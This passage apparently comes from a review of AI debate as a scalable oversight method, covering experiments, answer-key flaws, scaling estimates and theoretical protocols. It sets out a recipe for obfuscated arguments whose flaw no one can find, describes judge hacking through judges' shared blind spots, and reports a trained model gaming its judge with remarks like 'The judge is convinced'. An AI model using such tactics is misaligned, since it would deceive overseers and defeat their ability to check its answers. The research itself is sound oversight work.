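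That is what a method for supervising stronger models should do, but the critic in these experiments could agree with the proposer and had not been told to mislead the judge. On the successful pairs, judges who saw the critic's view scored within three points of the critic itself. A developer who used the critic's verdict instead of the judge's would therefore have obtained labels of similar quality. The judge matters more when the critic can't be trusted, and these results provide little evidence about that case.

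In the original debate game, repeated replies narrow a large dispute to something the judge can check. Neither these experiments nor those of Kenton and colleagues show this narrowing, since one round worked as well as several. The problems may have been small enough for one objection to settle, or the models may not have known how to use the later rounds.

### Trouble with answer keys

Testing debate without a hidden text requires an answer key that is correct on difficult problems. Elasky and Nakasako had earlier tried BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks. After debates, judges accepted 90% of the programs that failed its tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. In a later review, Elasky and colleagues flagged 646 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks.

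One task was to write a program that returned a series covering every day between two dates, including both ends. From 1 to 10 January is ten days, but the test required nine. The judge accepted both debaters' programs, which returned ten, but they failed the test.

In trial debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct final answers through nonsensical steps. If the answer key covers only the final number, a judge who rightly rejects the reasoning would be scored as wrong. The researchers plan to try marking schemes that assess individual steps, which would also suit debates in which critics attack particular claims.

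### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Because a judge who simply trusts an honest model will also be accurate, accuracy alone is a poor measure of oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring how much a model gains by arguing for the truth, which they call the agent score difference:

ASD = log *p*_true − log *p*_false

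*p*_true is the probability the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and *p*_false is the probability the judge gives the false answer after a model has argued for that. The score is the difference between their natural logarithms, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a score of about 0.29. A positive score means that a model does better by arguing for the true answer. The measure's main advantage over accuracy in open consultancy is that it doesn't depend on how often current models choose to be honest.

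The experiment used 100 problems from GSM8K, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The debaters and consultants were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Some of the Claude models had a calculator, which the judge lacked. To report the results, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, so the score equals 2(*p*_true − *p*_false) and can range from −2 to 2. From this score, one can also calculate the average probability the judge assigned to the correct answer when half the models argued for it and half against.

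| Method | Agent score difference | Average probability given to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy with questions, four versions | 0.28–0.37 | 57–59% |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37–1.42 | 84–86% |

Debate gave models the strongest incentive to be truthful, but the judge did only modestly better with debate than alone. The incentive was much weaker in consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think this is because talking with the consultant made GPT-4o-mini easier to manipulate. Another possible reason is that consultants had different instructions, which told them it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct.

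The calculator was meant to give the stronger side an advantage other than hidden information. But the researchers knew that debaters with calculators would rarely make arithmetic errors, so they asked for wrong solutions based on conceptual mistakes, such as adding instead of subtracting, which a calculator usually can't reveal. A missing calculator is also much like a missing text, because giving the judge a calculator would remove the disadvantage. Code execution or web search would create a larger gap, but giving the judge the same tools might close it too.

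Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative. They also warn that an average can hide rare failures. A single piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses could be catastrophic, so they suggest looking at the worst scores as well.

### Oversight and the ability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) try to predict how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which supervises, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. In debate, the debaters are Houdinis and the judge is the Guard, who wins by choosing the correct answer.

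Each model gets a separate Elo rating for each of its two roles, and the ratings work as they did in Khan and colleagues' tournament. Engels and colleagues compare these ratings with general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They expect a model's rating in a game to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, rise in a straight line once it can play, and level off when more ability no longer helps.

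On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but didn't have higher ratings as Houdini debaters. Results on QuALITY and PrOntoQA were similar, while on BoolQ ratings in both roles mostly didn't change with capability. Engels and colleagues find this promising because oversight might remain effective against very persuasive models if the judge is good enough.

A flat line for debaters means that, with a given judge, stronger debaters make verdicts neither better nor worse. Khan and colleagues had found that stronger debaters made verdicts better. We can't tell from the rising line for judges how much the debate added, because a more capable model knows more of the answers before any debate begins.

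Engels and colleagues also use their ratings to estimate the success of nested oversight. In this scheme, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the chances of success at each step and look for the best number of steps. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimate the following chances of success:

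| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated escape by an AI system | 9.4% |

The Elo formula predicts that a model rated 400 points higher will win about 91% of direct comparisons. Debate has the highest of the four figures, but the estimate means that the judge would have almost no useful signal. Comparing the figures directly is misleading because a judge who guesses in debate would be right 50% of the time, while a player acting at random in the other games would almost never win.

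The researchers extrapolated the estimate for that gap, assuming that the straight lines fitted to existing models continue and that the steps don't affect one another. They also had to prompt models to act deceptively. In their QuALITY and BoolQ debates, the judge couldn't see the article, so those results again combine missing information with differences in ability.

### How far the newer results go

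The experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, and Engels and colleagues mostly use models from 2024 or earlier, with some from early 2025. Elasky and colleagues use models from 2025 and early 2026. Valentine proposed testing strong debaters in front of a weaker judge who sees the same material. The 2024 experiments with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 have that form, but the debaters preferred the wrong answer to 16% of the text questions with nothing hidden. These debaters may not have known enough to help the judge much, as Khan and colleagues had suspected in their own abandoned trials.

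The pair of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash comes closest to isolating a difference in ability. The debater solved five times as many puzzles as the judge, and the puzzles depend very little on factual knowledge, so missing information can't explain much of that gap. The judge still labelled solutions much more accurately after hearing a critic. This is direct evidence that a stronger model's arguments can help a judge who lacks ability, which no hidden-text experiment could have shown.

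It is still a favourable case. A judge can check a proposed rule against the example grids cell by cell, so even a model that rarely finds the rule may recognise a wrong one. In research-level mathematics, a weaker judge often has no such check. The proposers were also trying to solve the problems, and their errors were ordinary mistakes that a critic could often expose with one counterexample. A debater trying to win with an answer it knew was wrong would have a reason to make the error much harder to find.

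## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which some step must be wrong, without knowing which one. Its opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to identify the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano described these obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020), after dishonest debaters had used them in debates between people about physics.

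### Debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano ran debates on problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They chose judges who reasoned well but found physics hard, and they hid nothing from them. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The judges' disadvantage was therefore closer to a lack of ability than to a missing text.

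Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. When debaters avoided precise answers, the researchers required them to state definite claims and then argue about one. When debaters used an ambiguous term and chose its meaning later, the researchers introduced cross-examination. With AI debaters, this means saving a copy of a debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know which part of the argument is in dispute. People can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement answered instead.

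Cross-examination forces a dishonest debater to either settle the details of its argument in advance or risk contradicting itself. If it settles the details, the honest debater is supposed to go straight to the flaw, but this fails when the honest debater can't find it. A debater with an obfuscated argument can answer every question consistently because it doesn't need to change its story.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments:

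1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend each of those points in the same way.

A version in formal logic shows why this works. Let *F* be a false conclusion and *A* a statement that is equally likely to be true or false. The debater claims that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. The debater can then split each claim in two with a new statement. After six rounds of splitting there are 64 claims, and only one of them is false.

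As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct arguments whose flaw nobody could find for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments were also long. One had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. At the points where it ended, the debaters disagreed most over whether a claim was 96% or almost 100% likely. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, a requirement the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

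This evidence shows that people can use the tactic, but not how often it would win. Barnes and Christiano describe examples but give no success rates, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The tactic's value was less clear in free-form debates, because dishonest debaters had easier tricks.

### An argument with 50 steps

Suppose a debater argues that a new dam will hold for a century. The argument has 50 steps, each summarising a week of calculations, and all of them have to be right. One step is wrong. The honest opponent has studied thousands of dams and is sure that this one will crack, because it resembles others that did. But every step looks sound, and there is only time to check one of them in full.

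If the honest debater challenges a step at random, it has a 1 in 50 chance of exposing the flaw. In the other 98% of debates, the challenged step holds up and the dishonest debater looks reliable.

The honest debater could instead say that every step has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the judge treats the steps as independent, the chance that the whole argument is right is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so the argument is more likely to be wrong than right. Yet each step on its own still looks 98% likely to be correct, and a judge who examines one will probably accept it.

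Even 36% is too high, because the honest debater believes that one of the steps must be wrong and so gives the argument almost no chance of being right. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to let debaters express this kind of dependence between claims. But the honest debater would still have to explain why one step must be wrong, and its reason is a pattern it learned from thousands of dams, which the judge can't check.

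Now suppose that the dam is safe and all 50 steps are right. A dishonest opponent can still make the same claim, that there is a mistake somewhere and each step has a 2% chance of containing it. If a judge initially considers the two cases equally likely and then sees one randomly chosen step hold up, the judge should lower the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 49.5%.

Judges can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest experts may need long arguments too. An expert often reaches a conclusion quickly by using concepts and instincts that a layperson lacks. Without them, the argument may become so long that the expert can't be sure of finding a mistake in it.

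Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. A fast test can show that a very large number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some value *X* and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one claim is false, but they can't tell which without learning something about the factors, which is far too hard. The researchers don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test, so failing to find one proves little.

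One reader suggested a similar remedy for physics, in which the honest debater starts a new debate about whether the argument is suspicious. The reply was that an expert may be suspicious only because they have solved many physics problems and sense that this approach makes things messy. Debate is better suited to knowledge from explicit reasoning than to knowledge from patterns in data.

Despite this problem, Barnes and Christiano think debate could verify arguments too long for people to check unaided, as long as the debaters can search them thoroughly or the arguments stay correct unless they contain many flaws. But they believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

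### Why a short story can't hide the flaw

In a QuALITY debate, an honest debater who doubts a claim can reread the whole story, and the claim usually rests on one quotation and an inference or two. Khan and colleagues limited each debater to 450 words in total, which would leave nine words per step for an argument with 50 steps.

The choice of questions also rules out the problem. Every careful reader had found the correct answer, so an honest debater could ignore a complicated false argument and quote the evidence for the correct answer.

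When honest debaters in these experiments failed to quote the best line in the story, a more careful search would have found it. A better model could do that search, and so could the same model if it checked the story paragraph by paragraph. With an obfuscated argument, the honest debater may search for the flaw as well as any available system can and still do little better than guessing. Better models might not help, since the dishonest side could use the extra ability to build a longer argument.

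*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that hiding information from the judge does not weaken the judge's reasoning. The honest debater can also find flaws easily, so success on QuALITY provides no evidence about whether debate works when an argument's flaws are infeasible to find.

The later experiments with nothing hidden also didn't produce arguments whose flaw nobody could find. In the logic puzzles used by Kenton and colleagues, the honest debater often found the error, but the judge ignored it. In the programming problems used by Elasky and colleagues, a critic could often expose a mistake with one small example.

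### Writing out the whole argument

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how developers might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. It identifies obfuscated arguments as the main reason debate could fail to reach the same verdict as a full human check, and calls for a proof that the chosen form of debate avoids this problem. Theorists have proposed several forms, each with its own assumptions.

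In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, Alice has to write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads it and names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For the dam, Alice would have to write out all 50 weeks of calculations. Bob would work through them until he found the error, so he wouldn't have to guess.

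This saves the judge time by making the debaters do much more work, and they must also predict very accurately how people would judge each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful system might reach an answer that no human-checkable argument of manageable length supports. They leave the problem of obfuscated arguments open in such cases.

Their simplest version also assumes that a person's judgment of a step never varies. In another version, Alice estimates how likely people are to accept each step. If Bob disputes an estimate, the judge tests it by collecting several judgments. The number of judgments grows with *K*², where *K* measures how much small changes in people's judgments can alter the final answer. In a chain where all 50 steps must hold, *K* is about 50 and *K*² is about 2,500, so checking every step would take less human effort.

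### Betting on where the flaw is

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each combination of them is to be true. Alice then picks a claim she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach something a person can judge directly.

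In a simplified version of the dam debate, Bob gives each step a 98% chance of being right. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so she picks a step at random and says that Bob's estimate is too low. Her reward is the true value of the step (1 if it is right, 0 if it is wrong) minus Bob's estimate. She therefore gains 0.02 in 49 cases out of 50 and loses 0.98 in the other:

(49/50 × 0.02) − (1/50 × 0.98) = 0

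On average, Alice gains nothing from a flaw that neither of them can find. Bob can also say that exactly one step is wrong, because he gives probabilities for combinations of steps as well as for each step. In the full game, Alice also earns a reward if Bob's estimate for a claim doesn't fit his estimates for its parts, and another if her original answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

However, a dishonest Bob can use small doubts to attack a correct argument. If all 50 steps are right, he can again give each one a 98% chance of being right and say the conclusion is false. Alice knows he is wrong, but his estimate for any single step is off by only 0.02, so she earns very little by pointing out the error.

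To deal with this, the theorem requires an honest Alice's argument to be stable. Let *ε* be the highest probability that any one of the smaller claims has the wrong answer. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, however those errors combine,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

When *ρ* is low, small doubts about an argument's parts can cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. If 40 of 60 studies support a drug, the majority disappears only if at least 10 of those 40 are wrong. If exactly 10 are wrong, chosen at random, each supporting study has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, so *ρ* is 4. In the dam argument, one wrong step is enough to overturn the conclusion. If that step is chosen at random, each step has a 1 in 50 chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 50.

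Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice can win against any Bob if she is honest, can answer every smaller claim and has a stable argument. They also prove that if Alice is dishonest, there is a Bob who can keep her average reward low with computing power comparable to hers, even if her argument is unstable. The game therefore prevents unstable false arguments from winning on average, but it also rejects true arguments for which Alice has no stable version. It is likely to reject mathematical proofs, for example, because every step in them matters. The researchers suggest that debaters could use software to verify the mathematical parts of an argument and debate the rest.

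The result is also far from a training recipe. It guarantees good behaviour only on average over many questions, not on each one. The computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims he has to consider at once. For 50 claims, one factor in the bound is 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, so Alice would have to divide the argument into small groups of claims over several rounds. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method for constructing him needs access to the correct answers, so training would have to find him some other way.

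An earlier preprint's definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects. The title may also suggest more than the theorem proves, since the game avoids obfuscation partly by giving up on true but delicate arguments.

### How much someone has to check

Two papers from 2026 examine how much work it takes to check a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose Alice carries out a computation with about a million simple operations and writes down every result, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge can settle the debate by reading 23 bits, 20 for the location of that result and three for the result itself and its two inputs.

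This is encouraging for supervisors with little time, but the theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob can always find the error. In the dam debate, he would need only six bits to name the faulty step, but he would have to know which step it was. The theorem is about the judge's workload and doesn't cover obfuscated arguments.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses arguments whose flaw nobody can find. Alice splits her claim into parts and says whether each part is true. Bob first calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in the parts. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part, so he never has to know which part is wrong.

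Their measure of sensitivity is equivalent to *ρ*. If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob has at least a 1 in *ρ* chance of picking a false part in each round. The table applies this to one-round arguments.

| Alice's argument | *ρ* | Bob's chance of picking a false part |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, all necessary | 10 | at least 10% |
| 50 steps, all necessary | 50 | at least 2% |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim, and a majority is enough | 50 | at least 2% |
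| 66 of 99 studies support the claim, and a majority is enough | 3.9 | at least 26% |

A bare majority is as fragile as the dam argument, because one mistake would overturn it. With 66 studies in favour, at least 17 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If that many are wrong, Bob can expect to find one of them after a few tries.

With *d* rounds, the chance of catching a false conclusion is at least 1 in *ρ*ᵈ. Repeatedly splitting the dam argument into halves therefore doesn't make it easier to check. Each split has a *ρ* of 2, but reaching single steps takes six rounds, so the minimum chance is 1 in 2⁶, or 1 in 64.

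Li and colleagues improve on prover–estimator debate. Their guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no form of debate can do fundamentally better if it relies only on people's verdicts, with no information about how people reach them. For the dam argument, their bound means that anyone who wants to be right at least 90% of the time, whether or not the argument is sound, has to check at least 40 of the 50 steps.

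The 2% chance therefore does not come only from a poor strategy by the honest debater. Improving on it would require a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, or a debate design that uses some further fact about human judgment or the limits of a dishonest debater. Li and colleagues leave open whether this is possible.

### What a test with language models would need

These theorems are about forms of debate that the hidden-text studies did not use. Khan and colleagues' debaters both had the same role and gave no probabilities for individual claims. The theorems don't explain the studies' results or gain support from them.

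No published experiment seems to have deliberately induced obfuscated arguments in language models, though one may exist. Results from people can't show whether models can use such arguments well. In the discussion of the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano's side suggested that models might, even if people aren't naturally good at it.

A test could start with arguments in which the experimenters have planted one false step. They would know where it is, but it would have to be too hard for the honest debater to find. The formal-logic recipe could generate many such arguments, though experimenters would need statements that the models can't quickly prove or disprove. A model that can check all 50 steps would find the false one, so it doesn't face the problem.

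The honest debater would also need to know independently that the conclusion is false, as with the fast test for factors. Otherwise, a loss might only mean that it didn't know the answer. Experimenters could then ask it for the probability that each step is wrong, and give it more and more time to search. If the debater soon finds the planted error, it had only overlooked the error before. If its probabilities are still little better than guesses after a long search, the argument is obfuscated, at least for that model.

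The judge should also see sound arguments of the same length and style, with a dishonest opponent claiming that they contain a flaw. Otherwise, a judge who distrusted every long argument would seem to perform perfectly. The judge must be able to check a single step, so that a wrong verdict doesn't just reflect confusion about the subject.

Prompting a model with the recipe would show whether it can produce these arguments. Researchers would have to train it to win debates to find out whether it would discover them by itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving the two debaters different roles, asking for explicit probabilities, and updating the critic several times for each update to the model that proposes answers, so that the critic has time to adapt to new tactics.

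Experimenters could also vary how fragile the arguments are while keeping their length the same. If a false conclusion needs all 50 steps and one of them is wrong, a random challenge exposes the flaw 2% of the time. Suppose instead that the conclusion needs only a majority of 50 pieces of evidence, and the dishonest debater claims that 40 support it. If the conclusion is false, at least 15 of those claims must be false, so a random challenge to one of the 40 exposes a false claim at least 37.5% of the time. If trained honest debaters found the single wrong step much more often than 2% of the time, they would be finding flaws in a way the theory doesn't assume.

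## Persuasion, prior beliefs and debaters trained to be honest

An obfuscated argument defeats the honest debater because it can't find the flaw. Three other objections apply even when the honest debater knows exactly what is wrong. The judge may be swayed by rhetoric or an existing belief, the honest debater may be unable to explain its reasons in a way the judge can follow, and a capable deceiver may argue better than today's models do.

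### Judges who already have an opinion

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that a judge might hold a false belief that no argument would shift. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes an unbiased judge, who starts with probabilities that match the real world and updates them on each piece of evidence the debaters reveal. A biased judge departs from this ideal, and a debater might learn to exploit the departure like a "bug". The paper also mentions cruder methods, such as bribery and coercion.

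The starting point matters even if the judge weighs evidence perfectly. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the debate = odds before the debate × strength of the evidence

Suppose the evidence would make an undecided judge 88% sure of the correct answer, which matches the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' human judges. That evidence favors the correct answer by about 7 to 1. A judge who initially gives the correct answer only a 5% chance would end at about 28% and still choose the wrong one. Real people might do worse, because they may also discount evidence against their beliefs.

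Hidden-text experiments largely avoid this problem, because judges have no opinion about the plot of a story they haven't read. But they still have intuitions about how people behave. Michael and colleagues found that the dishonest debater had played to a false intuition in 29% of the debates that judges got wrong, and that the judge had relied on superficial behaviour in 13%. Only about 25 verdicts were wrong, so these percentages represent roughly seven debates and three. These cases show that bias can affect verdicts about a story, but a belief someone has held for years may be much harder to overcome.

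### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested judges whose beliefs were known. From a pool of 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, which a judge could get wrong even while rightly believing that masks help.

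Each judge first answered true or false and gave a confidence rating. The judge then had three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, who defended a randomly assigned answer. After these rounds, the judge answered again. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
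|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points (p < 0.01) |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points (p < 0.01) |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (p = 0.2) |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points, so Rahman and colleagues' claim that it benefited mainstream judges most is true only in comparison with consultancy. The difference arose because consultants misled mainstream judges more. When consultants argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, mainstream judges kept the right answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges. A figure caption gives p < 0.01 for debate's lead over consultancy among sceptical judges, but the text gives 0.2, which is much more plausible for a gap of 4.7 points with about 220 sessions per method.

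Firm beliefs were harder to correct. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, debate changed the minds of 61.5% of those with confidence below 40%, but only 33.3% of those with confidence of 70% or more. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the confident group, which was not significantly different. Debate was better at protecting correct beliefs, since 13.1% of the judges who were confident and right switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 26.7% after a consultancy (p < 0.01). Irving and colleagues' worry seems partly justified, since two-thirds of the confidently mistaken judges kept their wrong answer after a debate.

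Judges were also overconfident after both methods. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges' stated confidence was only slightly more informative than a constant 50% after debates, and it was misleading after consultancies.

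This experiment tests bias better than it tests rhetoric. Two language models rated the persuasion strategies in the transcripts and found that debaters relied mainly on conflicting evidence. They rarely told stories or tried to build rapport or encourage empathy. The debaters also had reference sources to cite, so some of the improvement may have come from giving judges facts they lacked, as in hidden-text experiments.

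Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o play judges with the demographic traits and beliefs of the human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3% when they didn't, so knowing the profile didn't help dishonest debaters overall. But nobody had trained the debaters to exploit the profile, and a model playing a sceptic may be easier to persuade than a real sceptic.

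### Scientific claims with nothing hidden

Carro and colleagues also removed the reference sources. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as quantum computers, black-hole images and lab-grown embryo models. Each pair fell under a broader belief about its topic, either true or false, as in the earlier example of supersonic aircraft.

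The researchers recruited people online and asked them not to look anything up. Each person chose between the two general beliefs, then between the two specific statements, and rated their confidence. They then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy as a consultant, and answered again. Debaters could write up to 100 words per turn and did not know what the judge believed.

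The experiments produced 507 human judgments, but the main result for debate comes from the 92 people who judged alone and answered the same question before and after the debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028, adjusted for multiple comparisons). Nineteen people switched from wrong to right, and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% (p = 1.0), although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

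The improvement after debate is encouraging, but the debate group began well below chance. Fifty-three of its 92 members ended with the right answer, and a group that guessed by flipping coins would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The groups' final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, are also close enough that chance could easily explain the difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrected mistakes than that it made people reliable judges.

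People who began with the false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, and those with the true one from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant on its own. Judges' confidence before the debate averaged only 58 out of 100, because Carro and colleagues had deliberately chosen unfamiliar topics. We can therefore learn less about stubborn beliefs from their experiment than from the one on COVID-19.

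To see whether the corrections carried over, Carro and colleagues asked another 89 people about a different statement on the same topic after the debate. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original statement before the debate. The researchers say the benefit transfers, but 58.4% was not significantly better than chance.

### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues also had language models judge the debates. In one condition, the models received no instruction about what to believe. In another, the researchers told half of them to hold the true general belief and the other half the false one.

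| Judge | No belief assigned: before → after debate | Belief assigned: before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% (p = 0.044) | 51.5% → 52.5% (p = 1.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% (p = 0.16) | 52.5% → 53.8% (p = 1.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% (p = 1.0) | 50.3% → 60.1% (p < 0.001) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% (p = 1.0) | 53.8% → 60.9% (p = 0.022) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% (p = 0.068) | 52.3% → 50.8% (p = 1.0) |

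Debate didn't significantly help any of the three small open models, and Gemma 3 4B's score fell from 72.3% to 47.5% when it had no assigned belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the only model judge the researchers tested with consultancy, and debate did not beat consultancy with that judge.

The averages combine opposite effects. GPT-5.2 became more accurate when its assigned belief was true, but its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% when the belief was false. The debate seems to have pushed the model further towards whatever it had been told to believe. However, judges were told both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to see which side was right.

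Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. This would explain why model judges gained so much from debate in Khan and colleagues' experiments and so little in Carro and colleagues' own. Without an assigned belief, most of the judges in the latter could already answer correctly, probably because of their training. If the explanation is right, results from hidden texts will overstate how much debate helps a judge who is already confident and wrong.

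The comparison between human and model judges is harder to interpret. Carro and colleagues relied on benchmark rankings and did not report how accurately Claude Opus 4.5 answered the 100 questions itself. Some judges ranked only slightly below it, which leaves debate little room to help. People differ from models in many other ways, so the larger improvement among human judges doesn't show that debate works better as the gap in ability grows. The questions were also simple once a judge knew the facts, and no subject experts had verified the statements.

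### Predictable mistakes

In all of these experiments, the debaters argued about a fixed question. A debater that can choose where to take an argument could exploit a judge's biases more. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debate is vulnerable when the judge makes systematic errors, because debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Winning through the judge's errors instead of by being correct is called judge hacking.

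Suppose a judge decides 95% of small factual claims correctly. If the mistakes are random, the judge will be right about 95% of the time wherever the debate ends. But suppose 5% of the claims are about very small probabilities, and the judge gets all of those wrong and everything else right. The judge's average accuracy is still 95%, but a dishonest debater wins whenever it can narrow the dispute to one of those claims. The repeated narrowing that makes debate efficient in theory also gives the debater many chances to do this.

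Models can learn such tactics. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a model trained to satisfy a weakened judge, with no opponent, began adding remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. If seven jurors judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right about 87% of the time. But if they share a bias that makes each of them right only 40% of the time on some type of question, the majority will be right only 29% of the time, and a larger jury would do even worse. The benefit depends on whether the jurors make different mistakes, so varied juries should be harder to exploit.

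According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that juries should be robust against the worst claims a debater could steer towards, not only on average.

### What happened with panels

Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of panel. For the human panels, they took the majority answer of three judges who had read the same debate. The 72 panels were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards (p = 0.028). Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%.

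Most of this gain probably came from reading the debate. In a separate part of the experiment, 127 people read debates and then discussed them in small groups. Before the discussion, 63.0% were right, about the same as the majority votes. After three to ten minutes of discussion, 62.2% were right, but participants' average confidence had risen from 66 to 71.

The researchers built panels of three or seven model judges in which the side with the true general belief had one more or one fewer member than the other. Neither voting nor using seven judges instead of three significantly improved accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion (p = 0.022).

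Mixing different models on a panel did seem to help. In panels of seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which was not a significant change. In these uniform panels, judges in the minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time when they were right and 8.6% when they were wrong. In the mixed panels, they did so 11.1% of the time when right and 27.8% when wrong, so discussion more often moved the model judges towards the truth.

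These results fit Voudouris's argument but don't establish it. The varied panels had different demographic profiles as well as different models, so either could explain the benefit. The researchers also didn't test voting in varied panels. More importantly, the debaters weren't looking for a weakness that the panel members shared. A jury that improves accuracy on fixed questions might still fail against a debater that has learned which mistakes the jurors share.

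### Knowledge that a judge can't follow

In Irving and colleagues' example of unfamiliar mathematics, the honest debater has an explanation, but the judge lacks the concepts to understand it. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates raised a harder version of this problem, in which an expert suspects from experience that something is wrong but can't say exactly what.

A model trained on millions of medical scans may recognise early tumours far more accurately than any doctor, without relying on any feature that has a name. In a debate, it could point to a faint shadow and say that shadows like this are usually malignant, and its opponent could say that they are usually harmless. Seeing the shadow doesn't help the judge decide who is right.

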